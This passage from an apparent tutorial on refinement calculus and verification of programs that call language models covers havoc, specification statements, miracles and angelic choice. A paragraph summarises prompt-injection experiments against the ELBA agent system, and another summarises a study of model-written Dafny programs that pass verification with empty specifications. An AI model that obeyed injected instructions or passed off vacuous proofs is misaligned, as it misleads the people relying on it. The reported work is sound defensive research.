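fixed function:   0 ≤ f(p) ≤ b   ⇒   0 ≤ f(p) ≤ b            true
havoc:            ∀y. (0 ≤ y ≤ b   ⇒   ∀z. 0 ≤ z ≤ b)        false
```

If the model is a fixed function, y and z are the same number, so the check on y covers z and the program is provably safe for every f. With havoc, if the account holds 50 euros and the first reply is 20 and the second 80, the balance ends at −30. Security engineers call this kind of bug a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

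The right assumption depends on how the program reaches the model. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a language model as a deterministic function that returns a finite string for every prompt. The researchers set the random seeds to force this behaviour from a model that samples its words. That is reasonable for a model on one's own machine. A company that calls a model over the internet usually can't set the seeds, and the provider might replace the model between the two calls.

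A program that is correct under havoc is also correct for every fixed function, since havoc allows any replies the function could give. The converse is false, as the payment program shows. Havoc is therefore the safer assumption when we can't be sure the component is deterministic. The simplest way to fix the payment program is to delete the second call and pay out y, the value the program checked.

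If the program needs repeated calls to agree, it can store each reply in a table and check the table before calling the model. Havoc then models the reply only for prompts that aren't in the table yet. For the payment program, the proof can show that z equals y, because the second reply comes from the table. This agreement follows from the program's own code, so it still holds if the model changes.

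*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses a version in between. It describes a small programming language for agents in which a function, the oracle, supplies the model's replies based on the number of the call and the messages so far. Replies 1 and 2 can therefore differ even if the messages are the same, and the payment program is unsafe again. In a single run this allows as much as havoc does, because for any list of replies that havoc could produce, some numbered oracle produces the same list. The advantage is that an oracle is an ordinary mathematical object, so one can put a probability distribution on the set of all oracles, as the paper goes on to do.

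*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent as a deterministic machine that sends a prompt, receives one reply and moves to a new state. The paper's theorems depend only on which prompts and replies are possible, so they hold whether the language model is deterministic or random.

### The oracle in Language-Based Agent Control

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) models the language model as a fixed function, in a setting where the model's reply is itself a program. The paper's system, ELBA, works in Haskell, whose types record which effects code may have, such as writing to a file. When an application calls the agent, the model writes a Haskell program, and ELBA runs it only if it has the type the application expects. Otherwise the model gets the error message and tries again. For instance, if the application expects a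 plain integer, a program that deletes files has the wrong type, so ELBA rejects it.

The type check corresponds to the condition 0 ≤ y ≤ b, and the experiments tested it under something close to demonic choice. The researchers used tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in the data the agent reads, and altered the system so that the agents reading this data carried out those instructions directly. They ran 735 attacks on each of four models. ELBA has rules on the flow of information, which it enforces partly while the program runs. With these rules on, no attack succeeded. With them off, the system resisted between 425 and 621 of the 735 attacks, depending on the model. The rules also blocked legitimate work. With Opus 4.7, the system completed 351 tasks with the rules on and 523 with them off.

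In their proof, Zhou and colleagues treat the language model as "some arbitrary computable oracle function". The function takes the prompt, the definitions the generated code may use and a limit on how deeply agents may call further agents, and it returns a program. They leave out the model's nondeterminism, which they say is irrelevant to the properties they study. For applications that need determinism, they suggest a wrapper that caches the model's replies, much like the table above.

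Their theorem concerns a program's traces, the sequences of tool calls with visible effects that it can make. If Haskell's types guarantee a property of every well-typed program's traces, then the traces of programs with agent calls have that property too. The proof replaces each agent call with ordinary code that computes the oracle, checks the type of the result and runs it. The resulting program contains no agent calls, so the guarantee applies to it. For the guarantee to apply to the original program as well, the two programs must have the same traces.

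This step of the proof requires the fixed function. Both programs send the same query to the same oracle, so they receive the same generated code. The oracle must be computable because the replacement must be a program in the same language. The depth limit makes the replacement possible for agents that call agents, since a call at depth zero returns nothing and each further level uses only the levels below it.

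With havoc at each call, this step would fail as it stands, because the two programs might receive different code. For a property that can be checked on a single trace, such as never writing outside a certain folder, we can easily repair the step by comparing the two programs on the same fixed list of replies for a run. ELBA also avoids the mistake in the payment program, because it runs the same code that it checked.

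However, the theorem covers not only such properties but any property of the *whole set* of a program's traces, and nondeterminism can matter for these. For example, a deterministic language whose programs receive no outside input guarantees that each program has at most one trace. The theorem implies that this guarantee still holds after agent calls are added, which is true for a fixed oracle. But if a program uses a randomly sampled model to choose which of two files to write, different runs may write different files, so the program has two traces. Secrecy also compares several runs, so the claim that nondeterminism is irrelevant needs a separate argument for secrecy.

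## Specification statements, assumptions and miracles

Havoc constrains a reply only by its type, but a programmer often knows more. A supplier may promise that a number lies between 0 and 30, or part of a program may exist only as a description while the rest is finished. Carroll Morgan added the specification statement to Dijkstra's language for such cases, in the opening paper of Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner's *On the Refinement Calculus* (1988).

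Until then, people developing a program from the top down wrote a letter such as P for each missing piece and described P in a note beside the program. Morgan put the description itself in the place where the code would go:

```
w:[pre, post]
```

Here w is the frame, the list of variables that the command may change. If pre holds at the start, the command terminates, changes only w and establishes post. Its rule is

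```
wp(w:[pre, post], Q)  =  pre ∧ (∀w. post ⇒ Q)
```

The command guarantees termination only where pre holds, so pre must hold. The choice of values for w is again demonic, but limited to those that satisfy post, so Q must hold for all of them.

Suppose the shop relies on its supplier's promise and writes the model call as y:[true, 0 ≤ y ≤ 30]. The three-command price calculation needs −5 ≤ y ≤ 25, which gives

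```
∀y. (0 ≤ y ≤ 30  ⇒  −5 ≤ y ≤ 25)   =   false
```

because y might be 26. If the supplier promises at most 20 instead, the result is true and the program needs no check, provided that the supplier keeps the promise.

The formula predates the command, and Morgan found it in Hoare's 1971 rule for procedure calls. Under that rule, a caller who cannot see a procedure's code reasons only from its precondition and postcondition.

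### The frame and the initial values

The frame can change the meaning of a specification completely. Compare two statements with the same postcondition:

```
wp(x:[true, x = y], Q)     =  ∀x. (x = y ⇒ Q)      =  Q with y in place of x
wp(x,y:[true, x = y], Q)   =  ∀x,y. (x = y ⇒ Q)    =  ∀y. (Q with y in place of x)
```

The upper line is the rule for x := y, so x:[true, x = y] and x := y are the same command. If y is also in the frame, the command may copy x into y, copy y into x, or set both to some third value. If y is 5 at the start, x := y guarantees that y is still 5 afterwards, but the statement with the larger frame does not.

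Many postconditions have to compare the final state with the initial one, as the payment program did with b₀. Morgan reserves the subscript 0 for this, so x₀ in a postcondition means the value of x before the command. To calculate wp, one applies the same rule and then removes the subscripts:

```
wp(x:[true, x = x₀ + y₀], Q)
    =  (∀x. x = x₀ + y₀ ⇒ Q)            with x, y in place of x₀, y₀
    =  (Q with x₀ + y₀ in place of x)   with x, y in place of x₀, y₀
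    =  Q with x + y in place of x
```

This is the rule for x := x + y. The subscripts have to stay until the quantifier is eliminated, because removing them earlier would turn the condition into x = x + y, where the old and new x are no longer distinct.

### Seven commands in one notation

Several earlier commands and two new ones are special cases of the specification statement. If nothing appears before the colon, the frame is empty. E₀ is the expression E with each variable replaced by its initial value.

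| Command | As a specification statement | wp(command, Q) |
|---|---|---|
| skip | :[true, true] | Q |
| havoc w | w:[true, true] | ∀w. Q |
| x := E | x:[true, x = E₀] | Q with E in place of x |
| abort | w:[false, true] | false |
| assert B | :[B, true] | B ∧ Q |
| assume B | :[true, B] | B ⇒ Q |
| miracle | w:[true, false] | true |

Each entry in the last column comes from substituting the specification into Morgan's rule. For assume B there are no variables to quantify over, which leaves true ∧ (B ⇒ Q). For the miracle, the rule gives ∀w. (false ⇒ Q), which is always true because false implies anything.

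The textbook *Programming from Specifications* (Morgan, 1990) calls havoc w "choose w" and the miracle "magic". It calls the command written here as assert B an "assumption". In *Refinement*, Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock also call it an assumption, and note that others call it an assertion.

When B holds, assert B and assume B both do nothing. When B is false, assert B aborts and assume B becomes a miracle. Back and von Wright explain the difference by treating a program as a contract. A party whose assertion fails has broken the contract, while a party whose assumption fails is released from it. One party can assert the same condition that another assumes. If a bank's payment service accepts only amounts y ≥ 0, that condition is an assertion for the client, who must ensure it before calling, and an assumption for the service's implementer.

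If post mentions no initial values, one can also build the specification statement out of three of the commands in the table:

```
w:[pre, post]   =   assert pre; havoc w; assume post
```

If we work backwards from Q, assume gives post ⇒ Q, havoc puts ∀w in front, and assert adds pre. The assumption comes after the choice it restricts. For instance, havoc y; assume y = 5 has the same weakest precondition as y := 5, because in a proof the assumption removes from consideration every run in which havoc picked anything else. A computer could not run havoc y; assume y = 5 by picking a number and then assuming that the number was 5.

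### Feasibility

A specification statement can ask for the impossible. Morgan calls w:[pre, post] feasible if every initial state that satisfies pre allows some final value of w that satisfies post:

```
pre  ⇒  (∃w. post)
```

Any initial values in post lose their subscripts once the quantifier has been eliminated. In an example from Morgan's textbook, x and y are real numbers, and the statement y:[x ≥ 0, y² = x ∧ y ≥ 0] specifies a square root. This statement is feasible. Replacing its precondition with true makes it infeasible, because x could then be −1, which has no real square root.

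Feasibility is Dijkstra's law of the excluded miracle, wp(S, false) = false, applied to a specification:

```
wp(w:[pre, post], false)  =  pre ∧ (∀w. ¬post)  =  pre ∧ ¬(∃w. post)
```

The law holds if the right-hand side is false in every state, which means that pre never holds without a suitable w.

Back's 1980 rule obeyed the law of the excluded miracle by requiring ∃x. C separately. It differs from Morgan's rule on the command "any payment up to the balance b" when b is negative and no payment qualifies. Back's command then guarantees no postcondition, whereas Morgan's y:[true, 0 ≤ y ≤ b] guarantees every postcondition.

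Morgan prefers the second answer because it simplifies program development. Developers start from a specification and replace it piece by piece, making sure that each new version satisfies every specification the old one did. One common step strengthens a postcondition from post to post′. Morgan's rule allows miracles, so the developer only has to prove that post′ implies post. Under Back's rule, if no value satisfied post′, the step would turn a command that terminates into one that doesn't, so the developer would also have to prove that some value satisfies post′.

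Allowing miracles does not let incorrect code through. Ordinary code obeys Dijkstra's law, and no command that obeys the law satisfies every specification that a miracle does, so a development that has reached a miracle can never end in code. Morgan writes that infeasible programs "lose time, but not human life", though they can lose a lot of time because the mistake may go unnoticed for many steps. VDM, an older development method, tests specifications for feasibility. Morgan and colleagues recommend the same test at the start of a development, where failure means that the whole project is hopeless. They compare miracles with negative numbers, which make arithmetic simpler even for someone who only wants to count things.

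### A mistaken design step

Suppose the task is x:[true, x = 0], and a programmer decides, mistakenly, that the program should end with x := y. What must the part before it, P, achieve? The assignment establishes x = 0 exactly when y = 0 holds beforehand:

```
wp(x := y, x = 0)   =   (y = 0)
```

So P has to establish y = 0. The task allows changes to x only, and P inherits this frame:

```
P  =  x:[true, y = 0]
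```

The calculation succeeds, and the program P; x := y satisfies the original specification. But P has to make y equal to 0 while changing only x, which is impossible unless y is already 0. P is therefore infeasible, and no code can implement it. Cavalcanti and colleagues advise a developer who arrives at a miracle to return to an earlier step and choose differently. Here, that means replacing x := y with x := 0.

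### Miracles as parts of a program

Miracles also have deliberate uses. In one of Morgan's examples, a program has to perform z := f(c), where f is hard to compute but easy to invert. (A cube root would do, since checking one takes two multiplications.) The variable y might already contain the answer. Morgan writes two commands, each of which does the job under an assumption:

```
assume c = f⁻¹(y);  z := y
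assume c ≠ f⁻¹(y);  z := f(c)
```

Neither is executable alone, because each is a miracle wherever its assumption fails. Now join them with ⊓. Writing B for c = f⁻¹(y), the weakest precondition of the combination is

```
(B ⇒ wp(z := y, Q))  ∧  (¬B ⇒ wp(z := f(c), Q))
```

This is the rule for the ordinary program "if B then z := y else z := f(c)". In every state, one of the two commands is a miracle, which satisfies any postcondition Q, so the demonic choice guarantees Q exactly when the other command does.

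The example doesn't depend on where y came from. If y is a language model's guess at the answer, B is the check and z := f(c) is the fallback. The program is correct however bad the guesses are, and a good guess lets the program skip computing f.

Another paper in the collection uses a miracle to postpone a proof. A program adds up a bag of integers (a collection that may contain repeats) by repeatedly taking out some element x. Morgan wants to store the integers in an array a of length N instead, and to count with n how many of them the program has added. Recording that x is done then becomes n := n + 1. This is right only if x was the element a[n], and the original program, which has no array, cannot express that condition. Morgan therefore writes

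```
assume n ≠ N ∧ a[n] = x;  n := n + 1
```

In the finished loop, the command x := a[n] comes before the assumption in the same pass. It can read a[n] only while n is below N, and it makes x equal to a[n]. The assumption is therefore always true, so Morgan deletes it, leaving an ordinary loop over an array.

### Assuming or checking a model's reply

Let C be a condition that the rest of the program, S, needs from a model's reply y. A programmer can assume C, assert it, or test it and provide a fallback F:

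```
havoc y; assume C; S             ∀y. (C ⇒ wp(S, Q))
havoc y; assert C; S             ∀y. (C ∧ wp(S, Q))
havoc y; if C then S else F      ∀y. ((C ⇒ wp(S, Q)) ∧ (¬C ⇒ wp(F, Q)))
```

The top line is the specification statement y:[true, C] followed by S, and its proof covers only replies that satisfy C. The assertion requires a proof that every reply satisfies C, which is impossible if any value of the type violates C. With the check, the proof about S is the same as under the assumption, because S runs only when C is true, but a proof about F is also required.

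In the payment program, C is 0 ≤ y ≤ b. If the model returns an amount greater than the balance, the version with the check pays nothing, while the version with the assumption overdraws the account. The proof of the second version is correct, but it applies only to a model that never returns more than the balance, which is not the model the company uses.

An assumption is easier to defend when other code enforces it. If a parser passes on only whole numbers from 0 to 100, then y:[true, 0 ≤ y ≤ 100] describes the call and the parser together. The parser can be read, tested or proved correct regardless of what the model does. An assumption that rests only on a sentence in the supplier's documentation or the prompt has no such code to check.

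### Assumptions that no reply satisfies

A false assumption can at least be one that some model might satisfy. Contradictory assumptions do more damage. Suppose one employee of the shop records that the model's discounts lie between 0 and 30, and another adds that the loyal customers served by this program always get at least 35:

```
wp(y:[true, 0 ≤ y ≤ 30 ∧ y ≥ 35], Q)   =   ∀y. (false ⇒ Q)   =   true
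```

The call has become a miracle, so the shop can now "prove" that the final price lies between 140 and 200 euros, that it is exactly 7 euros, and that it is both at once, with or without a check in the code. A verifier reports success because every formula it has to prove is valid.

The contradiction may also appear only in some states, where it is harder to spot. The payment program with its assumption has the weakest precondition

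```
∀y. (0 ≤ y ≤ b  ⇒  b − y ≥ 0)   =   true
```

So by this proof, the final balance is at least 0 from every starting balance, even −5. With the check, the weakest precondition was b ≥ 0. The two results differ for negative balances, where no payment y satisfies 0 ≤ y ≤ b. In reality, the model might return 10 when the balance is −5, and the account would drop to −15.

Putting `assert false` directly after the call is a way to look for contradictions. If the verifier accepts the assertion, no run can get past the assumption. This check exposes the two incompatible discounts but misses the fault in the payment program, because the assertion fails for a balance of 50. Proving feasibility finds both faults. For the payment program, this requires proving that some y satisfies 0 ≤ y ≤ b, and the proof fails when b is negative. Changing the statement to y:[b ≥ 0, 0 ≤ y ≤ b] fixes the fault, and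 the weakest precondition becomes b ≥ 0 again.

Neither test can show that an assumption is true. The assumption 0 ≤ y ≤ b is feasible for an account that holds 50 euros, but a model can still return 80.

### Verified code with nothing to verify

A proof can also be worthless because the postcondition is too weak. Any code that terminates and changes only w satisfies w:[true, true], whatever it was supposed to compute. This matters more now that language models write both programs and their specifications, and a verifier's approval may be the only result anyone reports.

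In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in one published method, in which a model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler turns it into Python. They reproduced the method with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming exercises, with ten attempts at each exercise. They checked every program that Dafny accepted for an "ensures" clause, which is how Dafny states a postcondition, and for a clause that refers to a predicate or function in a separate specification file.

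| Exercises | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs whose postcondition refers to the specification file |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7 per cent of the "verified" programs had no postcondition. Dafny still proved some properties of these programs, such as termination, but not that they return the right answer. Most of them probably do, because 92.6 per cent of all attempts passed the basic tests for these exercises. Only 77.4 per cent passed a stricter set of tests, while Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent.

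The model was imitating the example in its prompt, not evading the verifier. That example declares a method without a postcondition and then lists expected results in "expect" statements. Dafny assumes an expect statement is true during the proof and tests it when the program runs. Running the program therefore exposes wrong results, but only for the listed inputs, as with any ordinary test.

The last column of the table is a weaker measure of quality than the one before it. A program that doubles a number and states r = 2·x as its postcondition is well specified, but it fails the last column's test because it refers to no separate file. A postcondition that refers to a predicate defined as true passes. In an example from the paper, a method should return the largest number in a list, but the predicate MaxCorrect requires only that the result be at least 0, so a method that always returns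 0 satisfies it, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

Dafny also lets programmers skip proofs. They can mark a statement as an axiom, which the verifier accepts without proof, or switch off verification for a piece of code. They can also declare a method as external, with its code in another language, and callers then rely on a postcondition that Dafny never proves. An axiom with the postcondition false is a miracle in Morgan's sense. Vempaty and colleagues mention axioms and disabled verification as known loopholes, but they did not count how often models use them or external declarations, and their test for postconditions would not detect an axiom.

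The researchers' system, VCG, rejects any component whose postcondition does not refer to the specification file. Before they added this rule, an audit found that about 27 per cent of the components Dafny had accepted would have failed it. After adding it, they used VCG to write Rust programs for two more sets of exercises, and ran hidden tests on the programs whose components had all passed. In one set 124 of 1,080 such programs failed, and in the other 229 of 1,545 failed. Weak specifications could have caused these failures, but so could errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests.

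For the second set they also tested the specifications directly. One check turns the postcondition into a program and tests whether it accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones. Of 1,316 programs that Dafny accepted and that passed the hidden tests, only 535 passed all the checks.

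## Refinement and why one proof covers every model

The proofs about the payment program describe the model call as havoc y, but the company runs a language model in that place. A proof carries over to the running program only if the model can replace havoc y without making any proved property false. Refinement is the relation between two commands that allows such a replacement. T refines S, written S ⊑ T, if

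```
wp(S, R)  ⇒  wp(T, R)      for every postcondition R
```

T then satisfies every specification that S satisfies, because if P implies wp(S, Q), it also implies wp(T, Q). Back and von Wright also prove the converse. By definition, S satisfies the specification with precondition wp(S, Q) and postcondition Q. If T satisfies every specification that S satisfies, it satisfies this one, so wp(S, Q) implies wp(T, Q).

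Back originally defined refinement through final states. T refines S if, from every initial state where S is certain to terminate, T is also certain to terminate and can reach only final states that S could reach. To show that the two definitions agree, Back fixes an initial state and uses the postcondition "this is a state that S can reach from there". S guarantees this postcondition, so T must too. Back describes the refined program as "more defined and more deterministic". For instance, x := 3 refines a demonic choice among the assignments x := 0 through x := 9, and so does x := 3 ⊓ x := 7.

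Morgan and colleagues give an example in which a refinement removes a choice and adds termination at the same time. Here div is division rounded down:

```
P:  if 2 divides x         → x := x div 2
    [] 3 divides x         → x := x div 3
    fi

Q:  if 2 divides x         → x := x div 2
    [] 2 does not divide x → x := x div 3
    fi
```

| Initial x | Possible results of P | Result of Q |
|---|---|---|
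| 6 | 3 or 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | none, P aborts | 2 |

To see that P ⊑ Q, suppose wp(P, R) holds for some x. If 2 divides x, P may run its first branch, so R must hold for x div 2, which is Q's result. If 2 does not divide x, then 3 must, since P would otherwise abort, and both programs compute x div 3. The reverse, Q ⊑ P, fails at x = 7, where Q returns 2 but P aborts. Although 2 is not an exact quotient, no specification that P satisfies rules it out, because P guarantees nothing from 7.

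### Who developed the refinement order

Back introduced this order in a doctoral thesis in 1978 and revised the thesis as the 1980 book. According to Back and von Wright, the topic attracted little interest until 1987 and 1988, when Back published an updated account and Joseph Morris and Carroll Morgan began to write about it, Morris in *A theoretical basis for stepwise refinement and the programming calculus* (1987). All three use the same refinement relation. Back's specifications had a single condition and excluded miracles, whereas Morris and Morgan, working independently, paired a precondition with a postcondition and allowed miracles. Morris also treated recursion differently, through fixed points.

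Greg Nelson chose a different order, one that preserves partial as well as total correctness. Morgan and colleagues object that it does not let a refinement reduce nondeterminism. Under such an order, y := 7 would not refine havoc y, and the argument that follows would fail.

### Every well-behaved component refines havoc

Let M be the component that supplies the reply, treated as a command. Suppose that from every state M

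- terminates,
- changes no program variable except y, and
- leaves a value of y's type in y.

Then havoc y ⊑ M. The proof takes five steps:

1. Pick any postcondition R and any state in which wp(havoc y, R) holds. By the rule for havoc, ∀y. R holds there.
2. Run M from that state. It terminates.
3. The final state is the same as the initial one, except that y now has some value v of its type.
4. R holds in the final state, because it holds for every value of y, including v.
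5. This is true of every run of M from that state, so wp(M, R) holds there.

The proof does not depend on how M produced v, so it holds even if M reads every variable in the program, makes random choices, or was built by someone who wants the program to fail.

Morgan and colleagues prove the more general theorem that a command refines w:[pre, post] exactly when, started in any state where pre holds, it terminates, changes only w and establishes post. Since havoc y is y:[true, true], the three hypotheses are necessary as well as sufficient. A proof that relied on the narrower statement y:[true, 0 ≤ y ≤ 100] would also need the component to keep its replies between 0 and 100, and a supplier could break that condition by retraining the model. A proof that used havoc doesn't need the condition, so it would still hold after retraining.

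### Replacing one part of a program

So far the theorem compares M with havoc y in isolation. In a program A; havoc y; S, there is code before and after the call, and the replacement has to be safe there too:

```
wp(havoc y, wp(S, Q))      ⇒   wp(M, wp(S, Q))        since havoc y ⊑ M
wp(A, wp(havoc y; S, Q))   ⇒   wp(A, wp(M; S, Q))     since wp is monotonic
```

The first line uses wp(S, Q) as the postcondition R, so the definition of refinement has to cover every R, not just the postcondition of the whole program. The second line follows from the first by Dijkstra's monotonicity condition, applied to A.

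The same holds if the call is inside a branch of an if, because the guards stay the same and the branch guarantees at least as much as before. For a loop, Back cuts off the old and new loops after n passes and proves the refinement by induction on n. Together these cases show that replacing any part of a program with a refinement of that part refines the whole program. In technical terms, the program constructors are monotonic.

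Some constructors are not monotonic. Morgan and colleagues define a bare "if S fi" that behaves like S wherever S is not miraculous and aborts wherever it is. A miracle refines skip, but "if skip fi" is skip, while "if miracle fi" is abort, which does not refine skip. The constructor is therefore not monotonic, and they warn that this limits its use in program development.

For the payment program with the check y ≤ b, the calculation with havoc showed that an account starting at zero or above never goes below zero. By replacement, this holds for every M that meets the three hypotheses. Nobody has to redo the proof if the company switches suppliers, the supplier retrains the model overnight, or an attacker takes the model over. A proof about one model would not transfer to others like this. If someone proves the program correct with y := 20 in place of the call, the result does not cover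 a model that returns 80, because that model does not refine y := 20.

### The converse for a single call

Havoc may look too pessimistic, since it allows the reply to depend on everything in the state. For a program that makes one call, however, this freedom costs nothing. Suppose the program is correct for every component that ignores its input and always returns the same value v. Then it is also correct with havoc:

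```
P  ⇒  wp(y := v; S, Q)                     for every v
P  ⇒  (wp(S, Q) with v in place of y)      for every v
P  ⇒  ∀y. wp(S, Q)
P  ⇒  wp(havoc y; S, Q)
```

Each line is equivalent to the one before. So if a proof with havoc fails because the precondition P is too weak, some one-line component y := v makes the program fail from a state satisfying P. In the payment program without its check, v can be any constant larger than the balance.

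Code before the call doesn't change this. Havoc y is a demonic choice among all the assignments y := v, and Back and von Wright prove that such a choice can move forwards past earlier code:

```
A; (y := 0 ⊓ y := 1 ⊓ …)   =   (A; y := 0) ⊓ (A; y := 1) ⊓ …
```

On the right side of the law, the demon commits to a reply before A runs, while on the left it chooses after A, knowing the full state. Both programs guarantee the same postconditions, so in a single call the extra knowledge doesn't help the demon. The law requires A to be conjunctive and can fail if A contains angelic choices.

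### Several calls and components with memory

With two calls, constant components are no longer enough. The payment program that checks one reply and pays out a second is safe with all of them, and with every fixed function, but not with havoc, which allows the replies 20 and then 80. A component needs memory to produce these replies to the same prompt without relying on chance:

```
h := h + 1;
if h = 1 then reply := 20 else reply := 80
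```

The variable h starts at 0 and belongs to the component. In practice, such memory could be a conversation that the supplier stores or a model update between the calls. The program can also supply the history by including earlier messages in the prompt.

If components may have memory, the converse holds for any number of calls. Suppose the program with havoc has a run that fails. A component that counts its calls can return the replies from that run in order, using a stored list that may be infinite if the run never ends. With this component, the program can go through the same run and fail in the same way. So a program that is correct for every component with memory is also correct with havoc.

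The theorem also has to cover these components in the other direction, although they change h as well as y. Treat h as an extra variable and describe the call as havoc y, h. By the same five steps, the component refines this command. Neither the rest of the program nor the postcondition mentions h, so the extra quantifier has no effect:

```
wp(havoc y, h; S, Q)  =  ∀y, h. wp(S, Q)  =  ∀y. wp(S, Q)  =  wp(havoc y; S, Q)
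```

If S contains more calls, one removes h from each in turn, starting with the last. The proof with plain havoc y therefore covers a model that behaves well for a thousand calls and badly on the next. Morgan and Robinson make the same point in a different setting, in Morgan and colleagues' collection. When a specification allows several results, an implementation may always return the same one or vary "from one execution to the next".

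### Components that break a hypothesis

The proof no longer applies if the component breaks any of the three hypotheses:

| What the component may do | Broken hypothesis | Effect on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Hang | It terminates | Total correctness fails, because wp(M, R) is false for every R wherever M may hang |
| Raise an exception | It terminates normally | The code after the call does not run, so nothing ensures Q |
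| Change the balance b | It changes only y | Any step that relied on the old value of b fails |
| Return text for an integer | The value has y's type | ∀y did not include the returned value |

If a component may hang, partial correctness can still carry over. Morgan and colleagues define a weaker relation for this kind of reasoning:

```
wp(S, R) ∧ wp(T, true)  ⇒  wp(T, R)      for every R
```

T now has to establish R only from states where it is certain to terminate. This works for a component that hangs on certain inputs and always finishes on the rest. But if T can hang from every state, wp(T, true) is false everywhere and the relation holds whatever T does, even if T empties the account whenever it finishes. Comparing wlp(S, R) with wlp(T, R) avoids this problem. If every run of M that finishes changes only y and gives it a value of y's type, then wlp(havoc y, R) implies wlp(M, R), and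 the program stays partially correct.

For exceptions, the simplest treatment is to count them as nontermination, as Back does for division by zero. This is safe for total correctness, since the proof then has to show that no exception occurs. Partial correctness, however, ignores runs that do not terminate, so it would ignore the state in which an exception leaves the program. A better repair is to catch the exception and record in a variable ok whether the call succeeded:

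```
havoc ok; havoc y;
if ok then S else F
```

An exception is now an ordinary outcome, and the proof has to show that the fallback F establishes Q too.

Sometimes the component needs no repair, because it breaks a hypothesis only in states where the program never calls it. Back has a method for such cases. In a branch that runs only if x ≥ 0, one may replace x := |x| + 1 with x := x + 1, although the two differ for negative x. First one adds the assertion x ≥ 0 to the branch, which its guard justifies, and then one proves

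```
assert x ≥ 0; x := |x| + 1   ⊑   x := x + 1
```

A model call works the same way. Suppose a model hangs on prompts above a certain length, and the program calls it only after checking that the prompt p is shorter. Proving "assert p is short enough; havoc y" ⊑ M is then enough, so M has to meet the three hypotheses only for short prompts.

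## Angelic choice, contracts and games

Every open choice so far has counted against the program, which had to succeed whatever the outcome. Some choices belong to the program, however. In the discount program, the programmer picks d after the reply y has arrived, and one good value of d is enough. Angelic choice, written S ⊔ T, models such a choice. Its rule has "or" where the rule for demonic choice has "and":

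```
wp(S ⊔ T, Q)  =  wp(S, Q) ∨ wp(T, Q)
```

Back and von Wright consider an angelic choice between x := x + 1 and x := x + 2. The weakest precondition for x = 2 is x = 1 ∨ x = 0, because the program can add 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

The angelic counterpart of havoc y can set y to any value of its type. Barman, Bodík and colleagues, in *Programming with Angelic Nondeterminism* (2010), call it "choose", a word that Morgan's textbook uses for havoc. From here on, choose y is always angelic:

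```
wp(choose y, Q)                   =  ∃y. Q

wp(havoc y;  b := b − y,  b ≥ 0)  =  ∀y. y ≤ b  =  false
wp(choose y; b := b − y,  b ≥ 0)  =  ∃y. y ≤ b  =  true
```

The last two lines are the payment program without its check. With choose, the program succeeds from every balance, since choosing y = b leaves zero. Barman and colleagues describe the operator as clairvoyant, meaning that it picks a value that suits all the code that runs afterwards, including any later choices.

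### The lattice of commands

The refinement order runs from abort, which guarantees nothing, up to the miracle, which guarantees everything. Both kinds of choice have a natural place in between:

```
abort  ⊑  S ⊓ T  ⊑  S  ⊑  S ⊔ T  ⊑  miracle
```

The middle steps hold because "A and B" implies A, and A implies "A or B". S ⊓ T is also the highest command below both S and T, because if R ⊑ S and R ⊑ T, then wp(R, Q) implies both wp(S, Q) and wp(T, Q), and so implies their conjunction. Similarly, S ⊔ T is the lowest command above both. An order with such bounds is a lattice.

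Back and von Wright allow choices among any set of commands, including the empty set. A demonic choice among no commands is the miracle, because a "for all" statement about an empty set is always true, and an angelic choice among no commands is abort, because a "there is" statement about an empty set is always false.

An ordinary if can use either kind of choice:

```
if B then S else T   =   (assume B; S)  ⊓  (assume ¬B; T)
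                     =   (assert B; S)  ⊔  (assert ¬B; T)
```

In the angelic version, a branch aborts if its condition is false, so only a branch whose condition holds can establish the postcondition. The two versions differ when several conditions can hold at once. The demonic version then gives Dijkstra's guarded if, while the angelic version resembles a menu from which a user picks any enabled item.

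All commands built from assignments, assertions, assumptions, sequencing and the two choices are monotonic. Back and von Wright prove a converse, that these constructs can express every monotonic predicate transformer their logic can describe. One angelic step followed by one demonic step is enough to express any such transformer S. From the initial state, the angelic step picks a set D of final states that S can guarantee, meaning that wp(S, D) holds. The demonic step then picks any state in D.

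This two-step program has the same weakest precondition as S for every postcondition Q. The program achieves Q exactly when wp(S, D) holds for some D contained in Q. If such a D exists, wp(S, Q) holds by monotonicity. Conversely, if wp(S, Q) holds, Q itself is such a D.

In (x := 0 ⊓ x := 1) ⊔ x := 2, the angelic step can pick the set {0, 1} or the set {2}. It can guarantee either x ≤ 1 or x = 2, depending on which set it picks, but it cannot guarantee x = 0. A plain list of possible final values, {0, 1, 2}, would lose this information. *Angelic Processes* notes for this reason that a relation between initial and final states can capture only one kind of choice. Relating initial states to *sets* of final states can capture both.

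The theorem's one limit is that the logic cannot describe most monotonic predicate transformers, because there are uncountably many transformers but only countably many formulas.

### Programs as contracts

Back and von Wright read a program with both angelic and demonic choice as a contract between agents, which may be people, computers or parts of a computer system. The contract specifies which agent makes each choice and which agent must satisfy each assertion. To work out what an agent can achieve under a contract, we treat choices by that agent and its allies as angelic and all other choices as demonic, so the analysis never needs more than two parties.

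Whether a choice is angelic or demonic therefore depends on whose goal we consider. A server's internal choices are demonic for someone programming the client, and the client's choice of inputs is demonic for someone programming the server.

*Reasoning About Interactive Systems* (Back, Mikhajlova and von Wright, 1999) treats the user's choices as angelic and the computer's as demonic. In one of its contracts, the user picks a non-negative number and a precision e, and the computer returns any value whose square is within e of that number. A correctness proof then shows that the user can get what they want, whichever of these values the computer returns. A proof that no user can crash the computer would instead treat the user's input as demonic, as Mamouras does.

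Their larger example is a dialog box in which the user may change the font and its size as often as they like before closing it. Adding an option is a refinement, because the user can still do everything they could before.

The natural side to take for the shop is the owner's, which makes the model's reply y demonic and the program's choice of d angelic.

### Winning strategies and the order of moves

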